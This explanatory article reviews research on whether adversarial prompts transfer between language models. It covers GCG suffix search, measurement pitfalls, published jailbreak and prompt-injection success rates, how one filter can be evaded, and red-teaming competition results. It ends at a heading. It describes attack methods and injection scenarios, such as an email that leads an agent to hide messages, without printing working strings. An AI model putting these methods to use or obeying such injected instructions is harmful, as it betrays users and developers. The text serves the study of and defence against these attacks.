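# Transfer of adversarial prompts between language models, and the comparison with software monoculture

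## What does it mean for an attack to transfer from one language model to another?

An adversarial prompt is an input, written by a person or computed by a program, that makes a language model do something its developer trained it not to do. Sometimes a prompt that works on one model also works on a second model, built by another company, whose inner workings the attacker has never seen. Researchers call this transfer. It can be compared to software monoculture, in which many computers run the same code and so share its flaws, as many web servers shared the Heartbleed bug.

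A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set these weights in stages. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and rewarding the answers people prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It mostly leaves in place what the model learned earlier, so an attacker can try to reach that knowledge by getting around the refusal.

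A jailbreak is an attack by the user, who wants an answer the model would otherwise refuse, whereas a prompt injection usually comes from a third party and the user is the victim. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studies attacks in which someone plants an instruction in an email, document or web page that the model will read while doing something else. For example, an assistant asked to summarize the morning's mail might find a message telling it to forward the whole inbox, and do so. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes it to models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

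Anyone can download an open model, such as those in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and inspect its weights. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The owner may also add filters that block harmful requests or answers. So when an attack fails on a closed service, it isn't always clear whether the model refused or a filter blocked it.

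### What the attacker gains

An attack found on one language model transfers if it succeeds on a different one without further adaptation. The first is called the source model and the second the target model.

An attacker who downloads a model can make as many attempts as their hardware allows, and nobody logs them. With the weights, the attacker can also calculate which changes to a prompt make a refusal less likely. The owner of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban accounts and limit queries. Transfer lets the attacker search for a prompt on the downloaded model and send only the finished version to the closed one. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes this route, and NIST also treats open models as a practical way to attack closed systems.

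Transfer can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary attack. Someone who tries two hundred finished prompts on a closed model and keeps the one that works has used the target to select the prompt. This still saves a great deal of effort, but the selected prompt's success rate is little evidence of how well the other 199 transferred.

Transfer is also different from universality, which means that an attack works for many requests or tasks. A string that makes one model comply with every harmful request and does nothing on any other model is universal but doesn't transfer. An attack can also transfer without being universal, as when a prompt works on five companies' models but only gets the answer to one question. Hofer and colleagues found injections that worked on tasks they had not been tuned for, but those computed on small open models did not transfer to OpenAI's GPT-5.

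Researchers observed transfer in image classifiers before they studied it in chatbots. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that imperceptible changes to images could make a neural network misclassify them, and that many of the altered images also fooled networks trained separately, even on different data. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using stand-in models trained with only 800 queries to the target. The misclassification rate was 96.19% for Amazon's classifier and 88.94% for Google's.

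### Counting successes

An image classifier's mistake is easy to recognize, because the picture has a correct label. With language models the counting is harder. The usual measure is the attack success rate. The name suggests a share of attacks, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it normally gives the share of *requests* for which an attack worked, and the attacker may get many tries at each request. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

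1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. One method in it collected 392 answers per request and kept the highest-scoring one, while a competing method collected only one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the difference is hard to interpret.

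Angell and colleagues draw ten answers to every prompt. On the source model they take the average score, which reflects how reliably the prompt works. On the target they take the highest score, which shows whether a persistent attacker would get through. A target that looks safe on the average may still fail on the highest score, so a transfer rate is nearly impossible to interpret without the number of tries.

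Language models answer some harmful requests without any attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave 50 unaltered harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The success rate was 24%, based on a second language model's ratings of how specific and convincing the answers were. A jailbreak that wraps the request in a nested science-fiction story scored 32% on Vicuna by the same ratings, so the story added 8 percentage points. Anyone who had developed the story on another model and reported 32% transfer to Vicuna would be wrongly attributing the other 24 points to the attack. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, account for this in some of their experiments by reporting the change from the unattacked model's score.

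A baseline of unaltered requests needs as many tries as the attack gets. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B each unaltered request 50 times, with the randomness of its answers set high, and counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had a success rate of 88% on the same model, with about 50 tries and a different judge. The high baseline may be partly due to the choice of requests, since the set included a question about how to use adult dating apps, which a model has little reason to refuse.

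### Deciding what counts as success

In this field, a judge is whatever decides whether an answer counts as a success. Many early studies searched each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted it as a success if they found none. This method takes very little compute and gives the same result every time, but it also counts off-topic answers as successes.

Later judges try to assess whether the answer would help the person asking. StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, gives a language model the original request, the answer and a set of scoring instructions. It produces a yes-or-no mark for refusal and two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The final score is

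(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

so a refusal gets zero, and so does an answer with no specific or convincing content.

The choice of judge can reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks with a phrase search, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. Each row below combines 150 cases, from 50 requests on each of three open models. The translation attack got four answers per request, the story attack got one, and the persuasion attack got five.

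| Attack | Phrase search | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation is the strongest of these attacks in the first two columns, but in the last column it scores lower than using no attack. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 of Vicuna's answers to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

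When judges disagree, someone has to read the answers to find out which judge is wrong. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers, covering 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase search scored answers 0.484 higher than people did on average, while StrongREJECT scored them 0.012 higher. The phrase search also tended to reverse the human ranking of the jailbreaks, with a correlation of −0.394 between the two rankings. Souly and colleagues' explanation is that jailbreaks that get past safety training often damage the model's abilities too, so it stops refusing but gives poor answers.

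Newer judges are better, though still imperfect. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 answers and counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes.

Errors of this size do more harm to transfer figures than to figures for the source model. Suppose a judge recognizes a share *t* of real successes and wrongly passes a share *f* of failures. If the true success rate is *a*, the measured rate will be, on average,

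*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose a judge has *t* at 90% and *f* at 10%, and an attack truly succeeds 90% of the time on its source and 2% of the time on its target. The measured rate is 82% on the source, slightly below the true rate. On the target it is 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate, and 9.8 of those 11.6 percentage points are failures that the judge wrongly counted as successes. An attack that hardly transfers therefore appears to transfer occasionally. A search for refusal phrases may do worse, because a garbled prompt tuned to one model can easily produce a confused reply from another, and the search counts that reply as a success if it contains no refusal phrase.

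The calculation assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models, which is optimistic. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each give harmful answers exactly half the time, scored by a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, which implies that the judge wrongly marks 16% of the first model's safe answers as harmful and 30% of the second's. They also cite a real case, in which two different judges often marked a certain kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1, a closed model from Anthropic, as harmful. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models, so a transfer study using them would have made Claude 2.1 look unusually easy to attack.

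This can be much less of a problem for prompt injections, because the attacker wants a specific action and somebody can check whether it happened. Hofer and colleagues run their attacks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and chat workspace, and count an attack as successful only if the action is carried out, such as sending an email or transferring money.

### Transfer has a direction

Suppose that of 100 attacks that break model A, 30 also break model B, and that of 100 attacks that break B, 90 also break A. The transfer rate is then 30% from A to B and 90% from B to A. The average, 60%, describes neither direction. If A is an open model and B a closed one, an attacker who develops attacks on A to use against B can expect 30% of those that break A to work.

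Numbers like these can arise simply because B is harder to break. Suppose that, of 1,000 attacks tried on both models, 300 break A, 100 break B and 90 break both. The transfer rate is then 30% from A to B and 90% from B to A. B fails on 10% of all the attacks, so if the two models failed independently, about 30 of the 300 attacks that break A would also break B, rather than 90. Failures that coincide more often than independence predicts are called correlated failures. The correlation is the same whichever model one starts from, even though the transfer rates differ by a factor of three.

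Comparing transfer from A to B with transfer from B to A is harder in real experiments, because the two directions usually start from different attacks. A program that computes an attack string on A would compute a different one on B, and the two strings may differ in more than strength.

The same asymmetry appeared earlier in image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits, one with 100 units in each of its two hidden layers and one with 200. Images altered to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Images altered to fool the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, perhaps partly because those alterations were slightly bigger. Angell and colleagues average their transfer score over both directions for each pair of language models. That suits their measure of similarity, which has no direction, but the average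 can't show which of the two models an attacker should start from.

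## Do attack strings computed on open models work on closed ones?

Transfer from open models to closed ones is the most useful direction for an attacker, and a program can carry out most of the attack. The program usually produces an adversarial suffix, a string, often meaningless to a human reader, that the attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. In 2023 such suffixes worked on several leading closed models, though less often than a reader might infer from the headline figures. Computed strings have mostly failed on the closed models of 2025.

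### How a program computes a suffix

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG). GCG searches for a suffix to the request that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing and repeating the request, because a model that starts this way tends to carry on with the answer. The search doesn't target a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers and the attacker may not know any of them. Targeting only a first word of agreement would be riskier, since a suffix could make that word likely by asking for a joke instead.

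The program tries to make the agreeable opening as probable as possible. Equivalently, it minimizes a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log *p*(opening | request + suffix)

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so *p* is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given everything before it. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 13.8 if the opening has a one-in-a-million chance and about 0.7 if it has a 50% chance.

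Testing every possible change to the suffix would take far too long, because a model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and any of them could go in any position. With the weights, the program can calculate a gradient, which estimates for every position and token at once how much the loss would change if that token went there. The estimate is rough, because a gradient is only reliable for small changes and replacing a token is a large one. The program therefore uses it only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on a random selection from that list, keeps the replacement with the lowest loss, and starts again. Outsiders can't calculate a closed model's gradient, so they need an open model as a stand-in.

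The gradient may matter less than this suggests. Hofer and colleagues computed prompt injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried choosing candidate tokens at random instead of using the gradient to shortlist them. In two of their simulated workplaces, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. The random version still requires calculating the loss for every candidate, which an attacker can do without limit on a downloaded model.

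Zou and colleagues wanted one suffix that would work for many requests, so they summed the losses for 25 requests. The program started with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on the earlier ones. To encourage transfer, they also summed the losses from several models. A suffix that depends on a peculiarity of one model will do badly on the others, so minimizing the sum should favor suffixes that exploit something the models share.

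This plan has a weakness, because the program can combine gradients easily only when the models split text into the same tokens. Zou and colleagues used Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chatbots that both descend from Meta's LLaMA, so a suffix could work on all of them by exploiting a peculiarity of LLaMA. They also saw signs of overfitting, in which the suffix becomes too specialized to its source models. Success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, although the loss on the source models was still decreasing slightly.

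### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on 388 harmful requests that they had not used to find them. In the text, they report success rates of 87.9% on GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. The detailed results in the same paper are lower for the two OpenAI models, at 86.6% and 46.9%. All these figures count a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked on it.

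| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request and an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna models (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
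| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

A single suffix from the Vicuna models therefore worked on about a third of the requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even this figure is slightly high, because Zou and colleagues computed two suffixes and reported the one that did better on the target. The last row allows up to four suffixes per request. For PaLM-2, they also tried each prompt eight times because its answers varied, so its 66% allows up to 32 answers per request.

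These effects are still large. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with fewer than 2% of the requests. A suffix computed on Vicuna, a much smaller model, without any access to GPT-3.5, raised that rate by more than 30 percentage points. This may be partly because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

Adding Guanaco to the search raised success from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude Instant 1 but lowered it from 34.5% to 29.1% on GPT-4. Joining three suffixes raised success a great deal on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, where the longer string more often produced a request for clarification.

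In some of the paper's more striking examples, a person adapted the attack to the target model, so these examples aren't transfer in the strict sense. When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request and got the model to comply with nearly all of them. The harmful answer that the paper shows from Claude 2 came after a word game that replaced the key words of the request with other terms.

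### A wider test on open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the method on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. In the title, "universal" describes attacks that transfer to every model. However, they found that a suffix that broke a model on one set of requests often broke the same model on new requests, including requests of quite different kinds.

Meade and colleagues computed three suffixes for each source, which was either one model or a group of models. They gave each target model 25 requests with and without the suffix, took one answer to each, and reported the difference in the share of harmful answers. To judge the answers, they used Llama-Guard, a language model that Meta trained to recognize harmful content, whereas Zou and colleagues had searched for refusal phrases.

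The first suffixes tested were computed on the Vicuna and Guanaco combinations from the 2023 paper. Some worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, two open chatbots with little safety training. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain in attack success was zero. The developers of these three models had trained them on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference training), as well as on examples to imitate.

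Llama-Guard misses some successful attacks. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, checked it against 2,000 answers that they had labeled by hand. It missed 52% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 8% of the others. At those error rates, a true gain of 10 percentage points would appear as 4. But these errors can't easily explain a gain of zero. Three suffixes and 25 requests make 75 answers. If the suffixes had worked a third of the time, as they did on GPT-3.5, about 25 answers would have been harmful, and Llama-Guard should have caught about 12 of them.

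Meade and colleagues then computed suffixes on the models with preference training, in case models that were harder to attack produced stronger attacks. These suffixes didn't transfer reliably either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, which have the same developer and differ mainly in size. But many of them barely worked on the model they were computed on. Suffixes computed on Llama 2 13B gained an average of only 4 percentage points on that model. When the search used both sizes of Llama 2 together, two of the three suffixes got no harmful answers from either. Suffixes that fail on their source models can't be used to test whether successful attacks transfer, so these experiments show that GCG often fails on well-trained models but provide less evidence about transfer.

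The search's results also vary widely between runs. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported 88% success on the requests used in the search, with Llama 2 7B as both source and target. When Meade and colleagues repeated the experiment, using a phrase search to judge success, the best of their three suffixes reached 84.6%, but the average was 50.0%. The best result is a fair measure of the danger, because an attacker can discard the bad suffixes and keep the good one, but it is a poor guide to what a single run will produce.

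Despite its title, the 2024 paper is consistent with the 2023 one, as Meade and colleagues acknowledge. Using the older judge, they matched the earlier results on four open models and found that suffixes still transferred to GPT-3.5, though hardly at all to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had shown that a program can find suffixes that work on some models it never used, including important commercial ones. Meade and colleagues found that a newly computed suffix does not usually work on most other models. Both findings can be true if transfer depends heavily on the target model and on luck in the search. The later results do contradict a broader claim that many readers took from the 2023 paper, that one string computed on a small open model would jailbreak almost any chatbot.

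### Results on newer closed models

Later papers have tested GCG suffixes on newer OpenAI models as a baseline for other attacks. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tests them on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) tests them on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Both also give results for the harmful request without a suffix.

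| Target | Request alone | With a transferred GCG suffix | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, standard requests | 35.0% | 55.8% | +20.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, requests with added context | 62.0% | 54.5% | −7.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, standard requests | 7.0% | 21.0% | +14.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, requests with added context | 20.0% | 41.8% | +21.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.3% | 31.3% | +15.0 |
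| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

In one row, the suffix made the attack less successful than the bare request. In the other rows up to GPT-4.1, it raised the success rate by 14 to 22 points. The success rate drops abruptly to zero on GPT-5, but not only for computed strings. Six of the eight attacks that the 2026 paper tried on GPT-5 (not counting the bare request) scored zero, and the other two were the paper's own.

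Better search methods have improved transfer mainly to the oldest targets. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the loss to penalize answers that begin by agreeing and then refuse. One suffix computed on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 30% for plain GCG, but on only 8% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and 4% to Gemini 2 Flash. The judging combined a phrase search, a check by GPT-4 Turbo and human confirmation. Plain GCG got 0% on GPT-4 Turbo in this test and at least 21% in the table above. Differences in the suffixes, requests and judges could all contribute to that gap, so success rates from different papers are only roughly comparable.

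An attacker can also make up for a low success rate by trying many suffixes. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, trained a small neural network on 1,686 GCG suffixes so that it could produce new ones almost instantly. The originals were computed on three small open models from different families. At least one new suffix worked on 99% of 100 harmful requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo and on 45% of those to GPT-4o. The GPT-4o rate was more than twice that of the best competing method with the same number of tries.

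A typical suffix could succeed far less often than 45% of the time. If each request got 100 independent tries and all requests were equally hard, a success rate of 0.6% per suffix would produce the 45% figure. Sending 100 prompts per request would also give the closed model's owner 100 chances to notice the attack.

SALSA dates from November 2026, but GPT-4o came out in 2024. A June 2026 study by Hofer and colleagues tested prompt injections instead of jailbreaks, on somewhat newer targets. They computed strings on Qwen3-4B to surround the attacker's instruction, kept the cases where the injection worked on that model at least some of the time, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. The percentages are averages over repeated runs, so one unlucky answer couldn't make a model fail the test.

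| Target | Injection computed for one task | Injection computed for many tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The injections kept a good part of their success rate on models of the same family, even one nearly 60 times larger than the source. Injections computed for many tasks did worse than single-task injections on the source model but better on every larger Qwen model. On Qwen3-32B, the many-task injections kept about three-quarters of their original success rate, while the single-task ones kept about two-fifths. This fits the idea that searching over varied cases finds injections that are less specific to one model.

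Some of the success within the Qwen family may have little to do with the computed strings. Each injection also contains the attacker's instruction in plain words, and on Qwen3-4B that instruction alone works about a quarter of the time in the simulated chat workspace and a fifth in the simulated bank. GPT-5 is a hard target for any injection. When Hofer and colleagues had a language model write and revise injections against GPT-5 itself, the best version succeeded only 4.7% of the time. The very poor transfer to GPT-5 should therefore be compared with that 4.7%, not with the 61.3% on Qwen3-4B.

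### What could distort tests on closed models

A suffix can fail on a closed model because the model is different, or because its owner has changed something outsiders can't see, such as by adding a patch. Zou and colleagues gave preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and expected their examples to stop working. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes an attempt to repeat some of the 2023 tests. The attempt failed to reproduce the figure for GPT-4 and, to a lesser extent, the one for PaLM-2. The thesis gives patches by OpenAI and Google as the most plausible explanation.

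A patch that blocks only the published strings wouldn't stop the new ones that Meade and colleagues computed. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have fixed the weakness in GPT-3.5, where Xu and colleagues' new GCG suffix succeeded 30% of the time, close to the 34.3% success rate of the best Vicuna suffix in 2023. So if a patch explains the failures on GPT-4, it was probably a broader change, such as further safety training, that OpenAI didn't apply equally to GPT-3.5.

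Small changes to a model may disable a suffix. *Snare* (2026) compares open models with versions adapted by LoRA, a form of training that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the old ones unchanged. Suffixes computed on the original model almost never worked on the adapted version, and vice versa. The paper is about a defense against suffix searches, so its adapted models may not be typical. But if the result holds more generally, a routine update could accidentally disable a suffix.

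Filters are the second possibility. When Zou and colleagues tested Claude, the chat website seemed to screen requests before they reached the model, while the developer interface did not. Boreiko and colleagues tested a simple filter that looks up how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a large collection of ordinary text, and blocks a prompt if it contains a stretch of very unusual pairs. Without the filter, GCG suffixes computed directly on ten open models succeeded on between 1% and 70% of requests, according to a judge the researchers had checked against human labels. With the filter, none of the ten rates exceeded 3%.

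An attacker who knows about the filter can get around it. When Boreiko and colleagues made the search avoid unusual pairs, the average success rate was 24%, compared with 28% for ordinary GCG with no filter. A closed service with such a filter could therefore appear immune to transferred suffixes while the underlying model remained vulnerable. It is not known whether any of the tested services used one. This filter would cause problems for a company with international customers, since it also blocked 29% of the test requests in German and 69% of those in Finnish.

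Filters and patches also complicate the conclusion by Hofer and colleagues that suffixes are largely specific to a model family. All of their Qwen targets are open and all of their other targets are closed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model family from that of any protections the closed services add. Tests among open models avoid this problem, because nobody can patch or filter a downloaded model without the researcher knowing. Transfer was unreliable in those tests too. Meade and colleagues found little or no transfer to several open families, and the thesis reports that suffixes did not transfer between Llama 2 and Vicuna in either direction. Hidden protections may therefore exaggerate the barrier between open and closed models, but they can't account for all of it.

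The choice of source model could also understate how often attacks can transfer. Vicuna-7B dates from 2023, and Qwen3-4B is far smaller than the models it was meant to stand in for. Hofer and colleagues list their use of a single source model as a limitation and suggest that searching over several models might produce strings that transfer better. GCG is also often weak on newer open models. In Boreiko and colleagues' tests without a filter, it succeeded on 70% of requests to Vicuna-13B but only 10% to Llama 3.1 8B. Another method, which combines a human-written template with a random search, reached 97% on the same Llama model, so a poor result for GCG doesn't prove that a model is safe from computed attacks.

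A source model that is harder to attack may yield fewer working suffixes, but those may transfer better. Of the three source models in *Snare*, Llama 3 8B produced the suffixes that transferred best, although GCG succeeded on only 9% of requests to that model in Boreiko and colleagues' tests. Three models are too few to establish a rule. Testing the idea on much larger open models would take a lot of computing time, since Hofer and colleagues needed about 22 hours on a high-end graphics processor for a single search for a many-task injection, using a source with only 4 billion parameters. None of these studies uses a leading open model of late 2026 as its source, or a closed model of that date as its target.

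## Do attacks written in ordinary language transfer more widely?

Many adversarial prompts are in ordinary language, and an attacker can write them without a search program or a model's weights. A planted email may pose as an order from the account's owner, or a user may present a harmful request as part of a story. These prompts depend on what the words mean to a model, not on the exact values of one model's weights, so one might expect them to transfer better than computed suffixes. The best evidence comes from two public competitions in which people attacked many models and the organizers tried the successful attacks on other models. The attacks often transferred, but mainly from models that were hard to break to models that were easier to break.

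### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, held in March and April 2025. Andy Zou, the lead author, also led the 2023 work on computed suffixes. Participants attacked agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, online shops or databases. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job and some rules. In one, the agent could look up the medical records of 100 patients but was not allowed to show any patient another's record, and participants tried to make it do so.

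Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models, without knowing which model they were facing. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model failed at least once in every scenario. Participants could type an attack into the chat or plant it in material that the agent would read. Planted attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as typed ones.

The organizers then took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on each of the others. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou (2025) put the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model. Attacks found on the more robust models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, transferred best. Attacks found on other models worked especially well against OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Models from the same company, such as GPT-4o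 and GPT-4.5, also tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

Zou, Lin and colleagues conclude that the models probably share underlying weaknesses, and they warn of correlated failures across different AI systems. High transfer rates alone can't establish this, because many attacks will work on a model that is easy to break, wherever they were found. Showing a correlation requires comparing the attacks that broke a particular model with all the rest. The figures from the second competition allow a rough comparison of this kind.

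### Reading the 2026 matrix

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition, which covered only planted instructions. The goal was also harder, because the agent usually had to carry out the harmful action without revealing it to the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the reply to the user revealed it.

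The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For the transfer test, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. They ran each attack once on all 13 models, including the one it had originally broken, and on two models that had not been in the competition. Four models can't process images, so the researchers skipped the 230 attacks that involved a screen when testing those models.

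Each row of the resulting matrix contains the attacks that broke one model, and each column shows how often each set of attacks worked on a given model. An attacker choosing a source model would compare the rows. A developer who wants to know which other models' attacks threaten their own model would read down its column. The table below condenses four parts of the matrix.

| Source of the attacks | Attacks rerun | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
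| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more (a repeat on the source) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | above 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | above 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The 44 attacks that broke Opus worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. None of the 276 attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus. Across the whole matrix, attacks from models that were harder to break generally did better on any given target. There were exceptions, since attacks found on Sonnet 4.5 worked on the more robust Opus more than 10% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government center that helped analyze the data, therefore slightly overstates the pattern when it describes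 attacks on robust models as transferring to weaker ones but not the other way around.

The diagonal of the matrix, where source and target are the same model, shows how often attacks worked when repeated on their source. Every attack had already succeeded there once, but many failed when repeated. The repeated attacks succeeded at least half of the time on the Claude and GPT models, and less often on some other models.

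This happens because a model's answers vary and participants could keep trying, so an attack that usually fails could enter the collection after succeeding once. A transfer rate of 50% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that half of the attacks were specific to their source model. Some attacks found on Opus may work as well on other models as they do on Opus.

The average for a target includes the attacks found on that target, so it can overstate transfer from other models. About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the full collection, succeeded against Opus. At least 22 of those were among the 44 found on Opus. That leaves at most 45 successes among the 2,635 attacks found on other models, or about 1.7%.

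### Why strong sources transfer better

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit something fundamental about how models follow instructions to overcome strong safety training, whereas simpler tricks are enough for weak models. The matrix fits this explanation, but it would look much the same if attacks differed only in strength and not in the kind of flaw they exploit. If every model had a threshold, and an attack worked whenever its strength was above that threshold, the few attacks strong enough for Opus would break nearly everything else, while many of the attacks that broke Qwen would be too weak for Opus.

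Either explanation implies correlated failures, and the figures show some correlation. Attacks found on Sonnet worked on Opus more than 10% of the time. If the two models failed independently, that rate would be about the same as for any other attacks on Opus, which is at most 1.7%. Both models come from the same company, but the effect also appears between companies. Attacks on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, worked 30% of the time overall and at least 44% of the time when they had been found on Opus.

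Some of this correlation may come from the scenarios rather than the models. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios used in the main rounds, but broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If those 13 scenarios are easy to attack on any model, that would make the attacks found on Opus look unusually transferable. Comparing attacks within each scenario would separate the two effects.

### What an attacker gains from open models

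The asymmetry puts an attacker who has only open models at a disadvantage. The four open models in the competition were all easier to break than the Claude and GPT models, and attacks found on easier models tend to transfer less often. Attacks from Qwen worked on Opus 0 times out of 276, which suggests that the true rate is below about 1%, though it doesn't prove that they never work. Even at 1%, an attacker would need to try about 300 different attacks for a 95% chance of at least one success, and Anthropic could observe those attempts.

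Some closed models are much easier targets. In the collection, 51% of all the attacks worked on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, and 53% worked on Qwen3 VL. Keeping Nova's weights private did little to protect it from attacks people had written for other models.

The most valuable attacks come from the most robust closed models. They are hard to find, because the attacker has to make hundreds of attempts on a service that its owner can monitor, but they probably work on other models too. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, his own account of the competition, Dziemian (2026) argues that an attacker who breaks the strongest model can likely break everything. This is plausible for someone with several such attacks. If five of them each had an independent 44% chance of working on a new target, the chance that at least one worked would be 94%. Attacks by the same few people are unlikely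 to be independent, so the real figure is probably lower.

Dziemian and colleagues also used the lack of upward transfer to decide what they could safely publish. They released 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that hadn't worked on any closed model. But they tried each attack only once on each model, so some of the attacks might still work on closed models. An attack with a 10% chance of success on each of the ten closed models tested would fail on all ten about 35% of the time.

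### A template that worked on nine models

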